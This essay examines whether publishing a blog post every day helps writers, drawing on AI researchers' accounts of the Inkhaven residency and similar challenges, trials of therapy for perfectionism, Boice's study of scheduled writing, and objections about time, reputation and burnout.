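Several AI researchers have written about their own months of daily blogging. In *I finished Inkhaven*, the AI safety researcher Lermen described the residency as stressful most of the time but recommended it to anyone who wants to write more or improve their research. Lermen often had trouble finding an idea and finished just before the deadline, too late to show the draft to anybody. Lermen suggested working on two posts at once, drafting one while somebody reviewed the other. Nanda had nobody reviewing his drafts during his month, so he missed no feedback by finishing late.

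A doctoral student in AI safety had published 23 posts in three years before arriving at the same residency. *Why I am writing 30 posts in 30 days* explains that the student's ideas had piled up in notes, conversations with language models and abandoned experiments. Readers of the student's research newsletter expected developed arguments, so the student started a second newsletter for lower-stakes writing. Nanda had separated the two kinds of writing only in his head. The student already felt a renewed desire to do research, but wrote the post only a couple of days in.

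People who fitted the posts around other work were less enthusiastic. One AI researcher joined the April 2026 residency while starting a non-profit and tried to limit writing to an hour or two a day. The researcher had never been able to write fast and largely overcame that problem, but had mainly hoped to write down a core view of AI risk and finished only about 10 to 20% of it. The researcher found it hard to sacrifice quality on subjects that mattered and came away positive but lukewarm.

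Another researcher followed the Inkhaven rule in November 2025 without attending Inkhaven, while working for most of the month and on holiday at the end. Most of the posts were mediocre by the researcher's own standards. About a third were old drafts, which the researcher finished by abandoning the original vision and writing down whatever was already clear. After ten days the researcher suspected that the month wouldn't be worth the stress, but continued because they saw value in keeping a commitment. They made the closing retrospective 499 words long, one short of the minimum, as a small act of revenge.

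The alignment theorist Dmitry Vaintrob had a problem much like Nanda's. Vaintrob announced a January writing project in *My January alignment theory Nanowrimo* (2025), describing a backlog of drafts that might be useful to others but that Vaintrob was reluctant to post unpolished. Vaintrob publicly promised at least three posts a week, allowed them to be of draft quality, and hoped readers would catch mistakes.

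Vaintrob was privately aiming for a post a day, and initially gave this a 5% chance of success. Three weeks into the project, Vaintrob wrote in *Writing experiments and the banana escape valve* of enjoying it but "hanging on by a thread" to both the schedule and sleep. That post was one of a few fillers Vaintrob had drafted in advance for emergencies. Vaintrob's list for the month has 21 posts, six of them in a shorter format.

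Readers gave the filler post 34 points on LessWrong, about as many as a technical post on how networks learn grammars (36) and twice as many as one on a function called the permanent (17). Nanda would probably take this as a sign that writers judge their own work badly. It could equally mean that more people can follow a post about writing habits than one about permanents. If so, points are a poor guide for a researcher deciding what to publish.

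Nanda's circumstances may partly explain why he judged daily publishing more favorably than some others did. He had just finished a degree, could spend half a working day on the blog, and wrote about advice he had already given to friends. The least satisfied researchers had less time, harder subjects, or both.

### Trials of related methods

No one seems to have run a randomised trial of daily blogging, but psychologists have tested treatments that share parts of it. The closest is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for perfectionism, in which a patient learns to notice and test the beliefs behind a habit. One of its tools is the behavioural experiment, in which the patient writes down what they fear will happen if they do something and how likely they think it is, then does it and compares the result with the prediction.

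A coach who went through this therapy later published some of the exercises. In one, the coach applied for a job after predicting a 90% chance of being rejected at the first stage. The coach reached the first round of work tests but not the second. A week after applying, the coach still found the application mildly unpleasant to think about but no longer felt anxious about it.

Riley and colleagues (2007), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Cognitive-Behaviour Therapy for Clinical Perfectionism*, assigned 20 people to either ten sessions over eight weeks or a waiting list. The waiting group eventually received the therapy too, and 15 of the 20 people had improved to a clinically significant degree after treatment. Galloway and colleagues (2022) pooled 15 trials of this kind of therapy, with 912 participants, and found medium to large reductions in perfectionism.

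Publishing a flawed draft and seeing how readers respond looks a lot like a behavioural experiment. Nanda concluded, as a therapist might hope, that his sense of a post's flaws was unreliable. But he didn't write down a prediction before each post, so he could have remembered his fears as worse than they were. Patients in these trials also kept records, examined their beliefs and usually had some guidance, so the trials can't show how much the experiments alone contributed. The trials make it plausible that exposing imperfect work helps, but their results can't be used to estimate how much a month of blogging would help.

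There is less evidence on scheduled writing. In *Contingency Management in Writing and the Appearance of Creative Ideas* (1983), the psychologist Robert Boice worked with 27 academics who had trouble writing. He asked one group to avoid all but urgent writing, another to write when they felt like it, and a third to write in every scheduled session or send money to an organisation they disliked. The groups averaged about 0.2, 0.9 and 3.2 pages a day. Those who had to write also noted a new idea about once a day, compared with once every two days for those who wrote when they felt like it and once every five for those who avoided writing.

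Boice's result supports having a schedule and a penalty, and it counts against the worry that forcing people to write leaves them with fewer ideas. But the groups were tiny, and page counts and self-reported ideas are weak measures of quality. His academics also didn't have to publish what they wrote each day, so the study provides evidence about regular writing but hardly any about the fear of being seen to make mistakes.

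### Time and reputation

The most common complaint about daily publishing is how long it takes. The writer Derek Sivers posted daily for a month in 2019. In *Writing daily, but posting when ready*, Sivers (2019) explained that he was stopping because each post took three to six hours and he had hardly worked on his next book. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) kept going for 367 days and 1,151 posts. He had fun, but found that the streak cut into his other projects, so he cut back to at least one long post a week. Even Gwern, who was at Inkhaven to coach, lost more writing time to it than expected.

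A fixed end date limits this drawback, and a slower schedule reduces it. *Halfhaven virtual blogger camp* offered an online version in which people published every other day for two months. Ten days into the first residency, Pace himself asked in *8 Questions for the Future of Inkhaven* whether daily was the right frequency. A slower schedule leaves time for longer pieces, but it also gives a perfectionist an extra evening to fiddle with each one. In *Day 15 of Daily Writing*, Congdon (2025) valued the deadline because it forced out a couple of posts that Congdon would otherwise have tweaked endlessly.

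Sivers's second objection was that his writing got worse. He was skipping the steps where he looked for other angles and doubted his first conclusion. He also felt he had broken an unspoken promise to readers that anything on his site would be worth their time. Several readers replied that they saw no drop in quality, though people who comment on a writer's blog are likely to be fans.

One reply to the worry about reputation is that writers and readers disagree about which posts are bad. *Why You Shouldn't Write a Blog Post Every Day for a Month* reports that a self-indulgent post about hunting down a text-encoding error scored higher than a more ambitious dialogue about numbers. Writers can also take weak posts down later or move them to a page labelled as first drafts. The author had been posting daily for only two days when concluding that the costs "mostly don't matter".

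Publishing under a pseudonym protects a writer's reputation more fully. A commenter on Pace's announcement had once posted daily for a month under the pseudonym Conor Moreton and found it extremely useful, despite already being an accomplished writer. But a pseudonym also removes some of the exposure that makes publishing a flawed draft a real test for the writer. The writer would also lose most of the career benefit, since nobody could connect the posts with them.

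### Who volunteers

Anyone who finishes a month of daily posts and writes about it has probably wanted to write for years. Inkhaven selected quite strongly for such people. The organisers based about 80% of their admissions decisions on samples of applicants' best writing, and most of those admitted paid and set aside a month. A participant with no interest in blogging would tell us more about how general the benefit is. Grossman, who had little appetite for writing, gave up within a week.

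In the announcement, Pace quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that new bloggers who post every day nearly always get somewhere or get good. This has the same problem, because people who post daily unprompted may already have the ideas and the stamina, and requiring others to post daily won't necessarily give them either. Alexander advised residents at the second Inkhaven but wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, "I'm too old to manage that pace".

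A commenter on the announcement predicted that the residency would mainly help people who already had many ideas, because daily posting favors whatever is easy to explain. In the commenter's experience, it did little to develop new ideas. Nanda's month fits this prediction, since most of his topics were familiar to him. The survey results fit it too, as residents reported less growth in generating ideas than in most other skills. But one resident told Pace that they had come with plenty of ideas and needed help only with writing them up, so low growth in generating ideas may not mean the format failed.

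This result is encouraging for researchers with many half-written findings. Gwern has often talked to people who finished impressive technical projects but never wrote them up, so nobody else could learn from them. Gwern compares a project to a pipeline in which failing at any stage leaves nothing to show. Over the six stages Gwern lists for a scientific paper, someone with a 60% chance of getting through each stage would finish about three times as many papers as someone with a 50% chance. That is well short of the tenfold gap Gwern suggests, but it is still a good reason to practise finishing.

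### People who need the opposite advice

Advice to lower one's standards can harm readers whose standards are already low or who are already doing too much. A commenter on Pace's announcement had taken part in National Novel Writing Month as a teenager, and one year found it so unpleasant that they avoided writing fiction for a long time afterwards. They worried that some people would see a post a day as the mark of a serious writer, and would lose heart if they couldn't keep up or burn out if they did. The commenter published one article a week. They often felt impatient to publish a finished draft, but waited a few days and were glad of the improvements they thought of in that time.

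Another writer, replying to Vaintrob, had kept up a daily exercise on and off for about 150 days and ended up bitter about the pile of writing, which had served no purpose. Nanda's advice to choose a project out of excitement would have steered this person away. So would the warning in *On Publishing Every Day for 30 Days* that such a challenge must not feel like self-coercion, though its author gained confidence from a solo month.

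When Nanda put his third daily post, about becoming someone who does things, on LessWrong, one reader complained that it ignored moderation. Nanda replied that some people do take on too much and need to hear the opposite advice. He had written for people paralysed by perfectionism and anxiety, and thought it "approximately impossible" to write one post that suited both groups. He believed that most people would gain from acting more, but admitted that he lived in a bubble. He told another reader that he didn't know how to help people overcome paralysis and choose well among opportunities at the same time.

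Sivers's alternative was to write every day and post only when a piece is ready. This suits a writer like him, who already published regularly and could tell when something was good enough. It keeps the practice and the clearer thinking, and it spares readers the weak drafts. It suits perfectionists less well, because they find it difficult to judge when a piece is ready. One of Sivers's readers suggested that beginners post weekly until they have learned from feedback what "ready" looks like, and then rely on their own judgement.
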